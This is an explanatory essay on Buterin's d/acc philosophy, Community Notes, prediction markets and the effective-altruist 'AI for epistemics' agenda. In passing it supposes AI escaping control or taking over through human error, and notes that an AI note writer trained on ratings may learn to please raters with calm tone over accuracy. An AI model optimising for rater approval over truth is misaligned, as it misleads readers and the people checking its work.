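# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and the case for epistemic tools as defensive technology

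## What is d/acc, and why does it count information tools as defense?

d/acc is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, set out in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defense easier relative to attack, and should favor ones that do not concentrate power. "Acc" is short for acceleration. The "d" stands for several words at once: defense, decentralization, democracy and "differential". Much of what Buterin wants to speed up is defense in a familiar sense, like vaccines and secure computer chips. But he also includes tools that help people tell truth from falsehood. His main examples are Community Notes, the system on the social network X (formerly Twitter) in which users write and rate corrections to posts, and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if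 an event happens. It is not obvious that such tools defend anyone against anything, and Buterin has had doubts about the word himself.

### The dispute of November 2023

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain without a central operator, and Fortune (2023) credits Buterin with creating the second most valuable one when he was 19. His essay joined an existing argument. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that praised markets and capitalism as the means to a far better future. A younger online movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", wanted all technological progress to go faster. Other people feared that advanced AI might escape human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on that danger since 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and by 2023 AI developers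 were mostly hearing from such people that they should stop. In November, OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, but backed down after employees threatened to quit en masse.

Buterin, who published on November 27, agreed in part with each camp. He thinks delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and he points to a century of rising life expectancy. He also thinks AI is unlike earlier inventions because it may exceed human intelligence, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%. But he objects to the usual remedy for that risk, "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". His example was OpenAI's board, five people who acted on secret information and would not explain themselves.

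### An older idea from effective altruism

The core idea of d/acc is older than the name. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, had long discussed "differential technology development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the substance of this idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He treated advances that help attack and defense equally as neutral for security, with an exception for countries "we identify as responsible".

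Influencing the order in which technologies arrive may be easier than banning the dangerous ones. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, looked at past bans and found that they tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in high demand. He suggests that the New World might have escaped its great epidemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, the exposition Buterin recommends to his readers, name three kinds of technology worth advancing. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant; defensive technologies limit the damage; and substitutes replace the dangerous technology. Buterin uses "defense" more broadly, for nearly everything he favors. When Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced the paper on a forum for effective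 altruists, they also saw merit in letting "technology" include methods and the design of institutions, which would cover the rules of a market or a voting system.

Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a re-branding of their idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis matters when choosing which technologies to support. Bostrom's list of broadly risk-reducing technologies includes information technology and the enhancement of intelligence, which Buterin would welcome, but it also includes surveillance, because Bostrom reasons that it makes regulation easier to enforce. In *d/acc*, his follow-up a year later, Buterin (2025) wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

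### From mountains to a choice of technologies

Buterin's argument begins with the balance between attack and defense. He defines attack broadly, as doing things against other people's interests that they feel a need to react to. Technology can make this easier or harder. He argues that where defense is easy, fewer people die, less wealth is wasted, and free and decentralized government has a better chance of surviving. Switzerland gives its cantons great power and settles major questions by referendum, which he thinks was possible partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Mountains also helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, keep their independence. He sees the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest.

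Buterin picked these cases, so they illustrate a mechanism but do little to prove it. He also supplies a counterexample when he writes that the defense he has in mind is like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle is about as defensive as a technology can be, yet castles helped a few lords rule everyone nearby. Ease of defense therefore does not produce freedom by itself. It also matters who controls the defenses, so d/acc has to require decentralization separately.

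Buterin thinks that following the formula "maximize profit" will not automatically produce such technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which public concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He thinks one generation of technology often repairs the damage of the last, but only when people work to make that happen, so they have to choose which technologies to speed up.

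In the follow-up, Buterin considers what happens when decentralization, defense or acceleration is missing. Decentralized acceleration without a preference for defense makes attack easy, so either catastrophe is a constant risk or someone poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. Defense under central control fails if the central authority is itself the danger. Slowing everything down gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats.

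All of this assumes that a defense can be built. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If any exist, he thinks, the only workable protection is not to learn them, and d/acc offers no way to ensure that.

### What the polls can show

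Buterin had some evidence that others share his distrust of concentrated power. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed ten years for everyone or monopolized by one group with a decade's head start, such as a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority chose the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. Buterin grants that the polls were small, but thinks the uniformity of the results makes up for it.

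Buterin's polls are decent evidence of the mood of his own circle, but almost none of the public's. As Nielsen points out, one would expect people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency to oppose central control. Asking on several platforms does not help much if the same sort of follower answers on each. The question was also a forced choice, so a vote for delay may only have been a vote against the monopolist. Even taken at face value, the result is hard to square with the rest of the essay, because the majority chose a delay as long as the one whose costs Buterin calls "incredibly high".

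### Atoms, bits and the question of who is attacking

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He then divides the world of atoms by size, and the world of bits by how hard it is, in principle, to agree on who the attacker is.

| Sphere | Field | What Buterin places there |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, large scale | Physical defense | Infrastructure that survives broken supply chains; satellite internet in wartime Ukraine; self-sufficient settlements on other planets |
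| Atoms, small scale | Bio-defense | Vaccines, air filtering, cheap tests, early detection of epidemics |
| Bits, attacker easy to agree on | Cyber-defense | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography that proves a fact about a person without revealing who they are |
| Bits, attacker harder to agree on | Info-defense | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

The last division is unusual because it depends on whether people agree, not on any property of the technology.

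If a thief breaks into someone's software cryptocurrency wallet and empties it, everyone agrees that the thief is the attacker. An engineer can therefore decide in advance that the defense must stop any transfer the owner did not approve, and a chip can guard the keys without anyone judging who deserves the money.

Scammers can steal from a wallet without breaking in. They get the owner to approve the transfer by lying about what the owner is signing or by promising returns that will never come. Somebody then has to judge whether the offer is a fraud, and a reckless investment can look much like a Ponzi scheme until one of them collapses. Buterin calls this an intermediate case. The wallet Metamask already keeps a database of scam sites and blocks its users from visiting them. Buterin wants wallets, and perhaps browsers, to do much more by default to help users understand what they are about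 to sign.

A disputed news claim may have no attacker behind it. Nielsen observes that people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping, and that today's misinformation can become tomorrow's conventional wisdom. Buterin, for example, complains that the World Health Organization went years without acknowledging that Covid was airborne. A fact-checker who treated the organization's word as the standard would have marked a true claim as false, harming the people they meant to protect.

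This is why Buterin calls info-defense "inherently more collective than cyber-defense". A device cannot work out alone which claims are true or which investment is a Ponzi scheme, so the defense has to draw on the judgment of a large and knowledgeable group. Community Notes does so by favoring notes that people across the political spectrum approve, instead of the most popular ones. However, a collective defense is not necessarily decentralized. Buterin suggests that browsers could carry something like Community Notes for the whole internet, but browser companies would then presumably choose the default settings. Nielsen worries more generally that although anyone may in principle modify open-source software, only a tiny fraction of people ever could, and everyone else takes what the toolmakers give them.

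Buterin prefers these tools to censorship partly because of an experiment that went badly. Gitcoin Grants, a program in the Ethereum community, used quadratic funding, which adds matching money to small donations and gives more weight to the number of donors than to the size of their gifts. In its fourth round, some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. For the fifth round, Buterin proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding. "Lots of people hated it," he reports. He concluded that groups handle rewards much better than penalties, and that this is one reason even democratic organizations leave penalties to a central board.

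Censorship is a penalty of this kind, and people fight over who gets to impose it. Better personal blocking tools, scam detectors and fact-checking tools would leave less to fight over. People also quarrel about corrective notes, which are still negative verdicts on somebody, but the stakes are lower because readers can ignore a mistaken note and still read the post, which they couldn't do if it were deleted.

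### Does "defense" fit?

Near the end of his discussion of info-defense, Buterin admits that he "can be justifiably accused of shoehorning". He says defense means protecting well-meaning people from ill-meaning ones, or sometimes from nature, but some of the tools he includes don't protect anyone from an attack. One example is pol.is, an online platform for group discussion where participants vote on short statements written by other participants, and an algorithm picks out the statements on which otherwise opposed groups agree.

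Buterin's interest in such tools comes from Ethereum's politics. In 2016 and 2017, when its community faced several contentious decisions, developers could consult Carbonvote, a poll that weighted each vote by the voter's holdings of Ethereum's currency. It showed them roughly what the community thought, but a few wealthy holders dominated the result. He thinks a modern version could draw on many other signs of membership in the community. He calls all of this "democracy acceleration" rather than defense acceleration. That label is fair, but it leaves the tools outside the argument about mountains and invaders.

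Buterin answered in January 2025 by adding a third dimension to his chart of defensive technologies, an axis running from "survive" to "thrive". He now describes Community Notes as a tool for highly adversarial settings and pol.is as one for reasonably cooperative settings, with very similar ideas behind both. He says prediction markets are useful in either setting. In the same essay, he says he had named prediction markets alongside pol.is as "progressive" technology in 2023, but he had actually listed them under info-defense, a small slip that suggests the label never mattered much.

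The new axis solves part of the problem, because whether a tool defends anyone depends on the setting. A method for finding statements that rival groups both accept can blunt manipulation where people are trying to manipulate, and elsewhere it helps people agree sooner. Pol.is therefore has a legitimate place on the chart. But "defense" no longer excludes anything, since almost every useful technology helps people thrive. Buterin argues that tools for surviving and tools for thriving tend to be closely related, and he lists examples such as solar power, which supports economic growth and also makes a country's energy harder to cut off. His examples can't establish a pattern without a count of the cases that don't fit. Community Notes and pol.is are closely related because their algorithms are similar, which is a good reason to develop them together but not to call both of them defense.

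### Who would pay for it?

Buterin hoped that d/acc would appeal to developers because it gives them something to do, which is to build profitable things but be more selective about which ones. Nielsen doubts that this is enough. Safety is largely a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. An appeal to values does not change that, so he asks how exactly the market needs to change. He notes that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Truth-finding tools look even harder to profit from, because a vaccine maker can charge for each dose, while a correction that anyone may read has no obvious price.

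For d/acc to last, developers must keep making choices by its criteria, and a community must keep admiring them for it, even after the people who began these habits are gone. Religions, markets and democracy have lasted in this way, but it is rare. If a later generation finds greater rewards in doing something else, the culture will probably fade.

Part of Buterin's later reply would change the market. He proposes legal liability for harm done with AI, which would fall on users, on the companies that deploy or develop it, and perhaps on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. Anyone who could be sued would then have a reason to invest in defenses. For info-defense, he mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising. That works where a court can establish that an advertisement is false, but applying it to disputed news claims again raises the problem of who decides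 what is false.

Buterin mostly puts his hopes in better ways of funding public goods. He concedes that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", so important projects will sometimes need outside support. Quadratic funding was an early attempt, but critics found that it rewarded popularity and gave nothing to obscure but essential software. Retroactive funding relied on a few expert judges, which gave an advantage to people who knew them. Buterin has since worked on "deep funding", in which jurors answer only narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a given outcome, and by how much. He prefers narrow questions because people are bad at answering broad ones. In a well-known study, respondents offered roughly $80 to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models then estimate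 the comparisons the jurors did not make, and the mechanism combines the models in whatever proportions best match the jurors' answers.

None of this has yet made funding dependable. *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, a proposal on Gitcoin's forum, still recommends replacing popularity contests with deep funding and drawing on steady sources such as network fees "instead of hoping donors show up". The Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, found the same weakness among its grantees. According to its *Project Odin* (2026), they rarely lack technical skill but usually lack a workable plan for lasting funding, and many depend on one dominant source. The comparison is loose because these are Ethereum projects, not fact-checking tools. But few communities have put as much effort into paying for public goods as Ethereum's has, and a public tool for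 checking claims would mostly have to raise money from people who have made less effort to fund such goods.

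## How do Community Notes and prediction markets work, and how well?

Community Notes and prediction markets both turn many people's judgments into a single public answer, either a note under a post or a market price. Both also have too few people willing to spend time on a question, and AI has begun to do some of that work.

### How a note gets onto a post

Contributors to Community Notes rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the algorithm counts these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then uses bridging-based ranking, which favors notes that people from opposed groups rate as helpful. If it chose notes by their average rating, the larger political side would get its favorites shown whether or not they were any good.

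To do this, the algorithm tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = global average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The global average reflects how favorable ratings are overall, and the rater term is higher for people who like most notes. The product at the end represents politics. It raises the predicted approval when the rater's and note's viewpoint scores have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note term is the approval left over after accounting for generous raters and shared politics. X shows a note when this term is high enough.

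The algorithm adjusts all the terms until its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings. Without any data on who is on the left or the right, it arrives at viewpoint scores because they help predict who will disagree with whom. In practice, the scores track political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

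A simple example shows the effect. Suppose 100 people rate two notes, giving 1 if they approve and 0 if they don't. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1, ten have a viewpoint of −1, and the global average and rater terms are zero. All 90 people on the larger side approve of note A and none of the other ten do, while 70% of each side approve of note B. The formula predicts the note term plus the note's viewpoint for the larger side, and the note term minus the note's viewpoint for the smaller side. For note A, these must equal 1 and 0, so the note term and the note's viewpoint are both 0.5. For note B, both must equal 0.7, so the note term is 0.7 and the note's viewpoint is zero.

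| | Approval, larger side | Approval, smaller side | Total approval | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

Note A is more popular, but note B has the higher note term. In this example, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so note A would still get 0.5 if 99 of the 100 raters were on its side.

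The live system adds regularization, a penalty on large values that pulls every note term toward zero. Li and Bakker explain that this penalty stays the same however many people rate a note, while the evidence that can outweigh it grows with each rating, so notes with few ratings score low. In 2023, X's public guide set the threshold for the note term at 0.40, which applies only to scores computed with the penalty, not to the toy numbers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note also needs about ten ratings in practice before X will show it. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the chatbot Grok.

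Buterin examined the system in an August 2023 essay, *What do I think about Community Notes?* He thought it came closer to the values of the cryptocurrency world than almost anything else in mainstream technology. No panel of experts picks the notes, and because X publishes the code and the ratings, anyone can rerun the algorithm and check the result. He complained that the full algorithm is complicated, with many extra rules around the core formula, and that organized groups might try to game it. In response to the criticism that too few notes appear on contentious topics, he said he would rather ten misleading posts go uncorrected than one post get an unfair note.

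### Do notes slow misleading posts down?

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on the subject researchers have checked. Miller and colleagues cite a review of notes about Covid and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. They also cite Slaughter and colleagues (2025), who estimated that reposts fall by 46% once a post has a note. Slaughter's team could not attach notes at random, so they compared each noted post with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of posts without notes, to estimate how the post would have spread without one.

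*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same researchers that reached different results. The first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, while the later one found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be right, since a note may slow the spread of the post it is attached to but appear too late to change how much misinformation people see overall.

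Posts that get a helpful Community Note wait a median of 15.3 hours for it and an average of 65.7, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by about 15 hours. If a note cuts reposts by 46% but only affects the last fifth of a post's spread, it prevents about 9% of the total. This estimate is rough because reposts and views don't accumulate at the same rate, but it suggests that speeding up notes would do more good than making them more convincing.

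Most notes never appear publicly. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of health-related notes never got enough votes to leave the "needs more ratings" status. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of all notes that raters find helpful has been broadly falling since May 2024. These figures make the system look worse than it is, because some notes should stay hidden, such as those that duplicate a better note or wrongly dispute a true post. Measuring how much misinformation goes uncorrected would require counting misleading posts without a visible note, which is much harder.

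*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed, 13,202 in all, later disappeared, and that notes about politics and health were more likely to do so. Some presumably disappeared because later raters spotted a flaw, but others may have been targeted by organized voting. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note refuting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The person behind the post then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and after about a day it lost that status. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

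The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but the formula makes it easier to suppress a note than to promote one. A note needs approval from both sides, so one side can't easily raise its score alone but can keep it low. In the toy case, ten people who reject everything would hold every note to 0.5 or less, however the other 90 rate it.

### AI-written notes

In September 2025, X began letting outside programs propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. A program must first pass quality checks, and its daily limit then depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that raters find helpful minus the number they find unhelpful, divided by the number of its notes with enough ratings to judge. A program with a hit rate of 10% can propose 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can propose 500.

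The most prolific program is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built on versions of Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, but used only 22% of the ratings. It saves ratings partly by monitoring its notes and deleting those that look likely to fail. X now shows 86% more notes a day than just before the first AI writer arrived. The system's own developers made this before-and-after comparison, and other changes at X may have contributed to the increase. Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of the posts with a visible note have no human proposal. They take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's note, though in some cases nobody else may have got around to writing one.

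Li and Bakker, at MIT, ran a more independent test. From November 2025 to January 2026, their own AI writer published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. More of the human notes reached "helpful" (18.0%, against 13.1% of the AI's), but people usually wrote first and collected more ratings, because X released a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. To correct for this, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only raters who had judged every note on a given post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18. That gap is statistically significant, but the difference in how many notes would have qualified for display is not. Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average, though the preference was weakest on the right.

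Both studies measure whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate. Raters in Li and Bakker's test described the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced, which is encouraging, but a program trained on past ratings learns what raters like. If they reward a calm tone and a respectable link, a mistaken note that has both may get through. One company also now supplies both the platform and the software that writes most of its visible notes. This conflicts somewhat with d/acc's demand for decentralization, even though the code is open and anyone may run a rival.

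AI has so far increased the supply of notes more than the supply of ratings. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose 59% while ratings per note fell 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose only about 3%. X's newer Collaborative Notes need still more human input. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions.

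### From a price to a probability

Suppose a prediction-market contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who believes the event has a 75% chance expects the contract to pay 75 cents on average, a profit of 15 cents, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 50% sells, which pushes it down. If the price settles at 60 cents, one can read it as a 60% probability set by traders who, unlike pundits, lose money when they are wrong.

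Market prices give only approximate probabilities, because traders can invest their money elsewhere. *How AI will save prediction markets* points out that if a year-long contract offers an expected gain of 5% and government bonds pay 6%, a skilled trader buys the bonds and leaves the mistaken price uncorrected.

Buterin thinks prediction markets can do more than forecast elections. In November 2024 he proposed "info finance", which starts with "a fact that you want to know" and designs a market to elicit it, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024). One version is a decision market. Ethereum.org's page on *Prediction markets* mentions a proposal that the organizers of Devcon, an Ethereum conference, use markets to forecast attendance in possible host cities. In Buterin's design, one contract would pay according to attendance in city A if the organizers choose A, and otherwise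 pay nothing. Another market would price the chance that they choose A. If that chance is 50% and the attendance contract trades at a price equivalent to 5,000 people, traders expect 10,000 people to come if A is chosen. The organizers could calculate the same figure for city B and compare. But traders may expect A to be chosen only if local interest turns out to be strong, in which case the forecast partly reflects that interest rather than the effect of choosing A.

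Most questions that matter to someone would attract too little money for a market like this to work well. Few people will do a careful analysis to earn a few hundred dollars, and obscure questions attract few careless traders to profit from. Buterin expects AI to change this, because AI traders work so cheaply that even a market with $10 of trading could give a fairly good answer. Someone would still have to settle millions of small questions whose answers depend on judgment. Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance* proposes having people examine a few at random. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and a trusted jury will rule on ten. Traders don't know which ten, so they have an incentive to predict the jury's answer on all of them.

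Deep funding applies the same principle with AI models competing in place of traders, while jurors check only a sample of the comparisons. This saves much human labor, but it also copies human mistakes. If the jurors overrate famous projects, the winning models will learn to overrate them too, across thousands of comparisons that no juror checks.

In a post of February 2026, Buterin extended the idea to prediction markets, quadratic voting and decentralized governance. He argued that all of them had struggled because human attention is limited, and HODL FM quotes him as saying that "LLMs remove that limitation, and massively scale human judgement". LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Community Notes is the best large-scale test of this claim so far, and AI has done much more there to remove the limit on writing notes than the limit on judging them.

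### How good are the prices?

Polymarket, the platform Buterin follows most closely, had its main public success in the 2024 US presidential election. It gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance beforehand. On election night, it showed him above 95% while some news outlets still suggested Kamala Harris could win, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket can serve as an effective source of information, Buterin says*. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* praises the speed and accuracy of its state calls but disputes the earlier odds. The result can't settle that dispute, because a 60% forecast is compatible with either candidate winning.

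*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) provides a fairer test because it covers many questions, with more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of that campaign. On PredictIt, 93% of markets forecast the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts also differed between platforms, which should not happen if traders quickly exploit mistakes. The platforms did not all offer markets on the same questions, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, PredictIt, which limited how much each trader could stake, did better than rivals with much higher trading volume.

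Prediction markets can also be manipulated. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed trades to shift the price in 817 randomly chosen markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. This is a particular problem for info finance, because its millions of tiny markets would have few human traders and often no outside estimate. AI traders might correct a distorted price quickly, but if most of them run on similar models, they may make the same mistakes.

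Insider trading is harder to judge. A person who bets on secret knowledge makes the price more accurate, and so more useful to readers, but the trader on the other side loses, and the secret may be one that nobody should sell. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* (Dubach, 2026) collects several cases, including one from February 2026 in which Israeli authorities indicted two people accused of betting with classified information. A bet can also give people a reason to change the facts or the reporting of them, and people have already threatened journalists to make them alter their coverage. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) lists "corruption-prone event contracts" alongside insider trading and manipulation. Of the three problems, these contracts may be the most serious for a tool meant to defend the truth, since a false report that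 settles a market misleads everyone who reads it.

About 70% of Polymarket's traders lose money, according to a study mentioned in *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets* (Capozzalo and Omelchenko, 2026). *How AI will save prediction markets* summarizes work by Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026), who analyzed the platform's complete transaction history. They classed about 3% of accounts as skilled winners, and those accounts took more than 30% of the gains. So the price mostly reflects the views of a small, well-informed group that profits from other traders' losses. The price can still be right, but "the wisdom of crowds" is a poor description of it.

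### Did Buterin change his mind?

Benzinga's *Ethereum Creator Vitalik Buterin Finds Prediction Platforms Like Polymarket, Kalshi 'Healthier'* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Buterin called prediction markets "healthier" than ordinary financial markets. He argued that their prices can't go below 0 or above 1, which leaves less room for bubbles. Two months later he wrote that the markets "seem to be over-converging to an unhealthy product market fit". He meant bets on sports and very short-term cryptocurrency prices, which he thinks bring in revenue but give society little information. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* notes that he had invested in Polymarket and defended some of its more controversial markets.

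Buterin did not give up on prediction markets, and he still thought their prices could be a useful signal alongside the news. His attitude to the traders who lose money changed most. In 2024 he saw a shortage of naive traders as a practical obstacle, because skilled traders had nobody to profit from. By 2026 he saw that relying on naive traders gives a platform a reason to attract people with bad judgment and keep them betting.

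Buterin wants the losses in prediction markets to fall on people who get something in return. According to MEXC, he has two groups in mind. "Info buyers" knowingly subsidize a market because they want the information it produces. "Hedgers" use a market as insurance. For example, a business that would suffer under a new government might pay 62 cents for a contract with a 60% chance of paying $1, accepting a small expected loss for the protection. Buterin is most hopeful about hedging, and he imagines baskets of contracts that match a person's future expenses and could even replace currency.

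Hedging might well make the business healthier, though it would move prices slightly away from the true probabilities. It would do less for info-defense, because people insure against elections and rising rents, but hardly anyone needs insurance against a false rumor. Markets on disputed claims would therefore depend mainly on info buyers, who would face the usual problem of paying for a public good.

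## How does d/acc differ from the effective-altruist case for using AI to improve judgment?

Some effective altruists are willing to fund tools that help people find the truth, but for a different reason than Buterin's. They worry less about liars than about powerful people making honest mistakes while AI changes the world around them. They call the field "AI for epistemics", meaning the use of AI to improve how people and institutions form beliefs, forecast, reason and decide.

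Much of the effective-altruist case comes from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Lukas Finnveden set it out in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), and Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt extended it in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Later that year 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice along effective-altruist lines, published Zershaaneh Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which adapts the case for people choosing a career.

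### An argument about honest mistakes

The effective-altruist argument starts from the possibility that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Governments and companies may then have months for decisions that once took years. They already make bad decisions at the ordinary pace. As examples, 80,000 Hours cites the weak response to early Covid warnings and wars that every side later regretted.

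Finnveden thinks such mistakes account for most of the danger from AI. Almost nobody in power wants AI to take over, so if it did, the likely cause would be an "unforced error" by people who underestimated the risk. He says his estimate of that risk would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is one researcher's judgment, and it assumes that people who understood the risk would act differently. A company that understands the danger but fears losing to a rival might go ahead anyway. For cases like that, Forethought also wants AI tools that negotiate agreements and check that the parties keep them.

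AI will affect what people believe whether or not anyone plans it. Finnveden (2024) writes in *Project ideas* that AI could give people excellent help with hard decisions, but that people could also use it to spread falsehoods. Researchers can control what information an AI has seen, so they can run repeatable experiments on which ways of reasoning lead to true answers, which is hard to do with human experts. But people who leave every important decision to AIs have less reason to keep their own beliefs accurate.

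Companies will build some of these tools for profit, such as forecasting systems for financial traders, but they have little reason to build tools for thinking about ethics. Even valuable inventions can arrive late. 80,000 Hours points out that scientists had proved the technology behind the mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, yet the Covid vaccines came almost a year into the pandemic. A small speed-up could matter if it changes the order of events. Suppose a tool for checking compliance with a safety agreement would normally arrive three months after the dangerous AI that the agreement covers. If developers finished the tool six months sooner, it would arrive three months before that AI. Forethought suggests speeding up such tools by collecting datasets of past mistakes for AIs to learn from and writing benchmarks that developers will compete to beat.

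Finally, early choices may persist. It takes good reasoning to recognize a better method, so people who reason badly can't tell which method to trust. People may also accept a truth-finding method more readily before they learn which of their beliefs it will contradict. Finnveden calls this part of the case less solid than the rest. If early choices don't persist, the tools would still help, but a delay would do less harm.

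### What effective altruists want to build

The list includes AI fact-checkers, forecasters, strategic analysts and aids to moral reflection. Finnveden describes the forecasters in most detail. Some AIs would write questions about tomorrow's news, others would answer them, and others would check the answers against the next day's paper. This would produce huge amounts of training data. Forecasts for the next one to twelve months would yield fewer results, so researchers would study which kinds of reasoning had done well. Beyond a year there would be almost no results to learn from, and people would have to judge arguments by what had worked for shorter-term forecasts.

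One way around this is "past-casting", in which researchers train a model only on old data and ask it about events that have since happened. This is harder than it sounds because an old news article may contain later edits that reveal the outcome.

Much of this work could become obsolete quickly. Finnveden expects general-purpose models to overtake many specialized tools, so he prefers projects that get better as computing power grows, such as automating the writing and marking of questions. Forethought thinks roughly 30% of people working on existential risk should focus now on making AI tools of this general kind. But 80,000 Hours would start with a few hundred people, because nobody yet knows which projects will help and some could do harm. For example, a good forecasting system might make AIs better at dangerous planning or help a faction seize power.

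80,000 Hours replies that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. That is a reasonable point about the average user, but one determined group with better tools than everyone else could still seize power. The article therefore recommends spreading the tools widely, which is close to Buterin's position.

### Where the two cases part

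Buterin explained his own position at length to 80,000 Hours in a 2024 interview, which makes a fairly direct comparison possible.

| | d/acc | AI for epistemics |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Attackers, and also any authority that decides for everyone what is true, as Buterin told 80,000 Hours | Poor judgment among mostly well-meaning people, according to 80,000 Hours |
| First users | Anyone with a wallet, a browser or a social media account, in Buterin's proposals | AI companies and governments, whose decisions Finnveden especially wants to improve |
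| Role of AI | One participant among others, such as a trader in the markets Buterin hopes to enlarge | The main forecaster and fact-checker, in Forethought's plans |
| Ground for trust | An open algorithm that favors no group in advance, as Buterin told 80,000 Hours | Track records and independent tests, which Finnveden recommends |
| Moral reflection | No dedicated tool; Buterin comes nearest with pol.is, which finds agreement between groups | AI help with moral questions, which Forethought hopes will prevent catastrophic errors |

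The texts support each entry, but pairing them is an interpretation. The last row stretches Buterin's meaning the most, since he recommends pol.is for making group decisions, not for working out what is right.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin, suggested that people who argue about AI may really be divided by how much they trust authority. Wiblin traced his own trust to growing up in Australia, where the authorities made mistakes but meant well. Buterin answered that he was from "Mother Russia". He had already described how the Russian government lets a protest go ahead, then uses facial recognition to identify the participants and sends someone to their doors days or weeks later.

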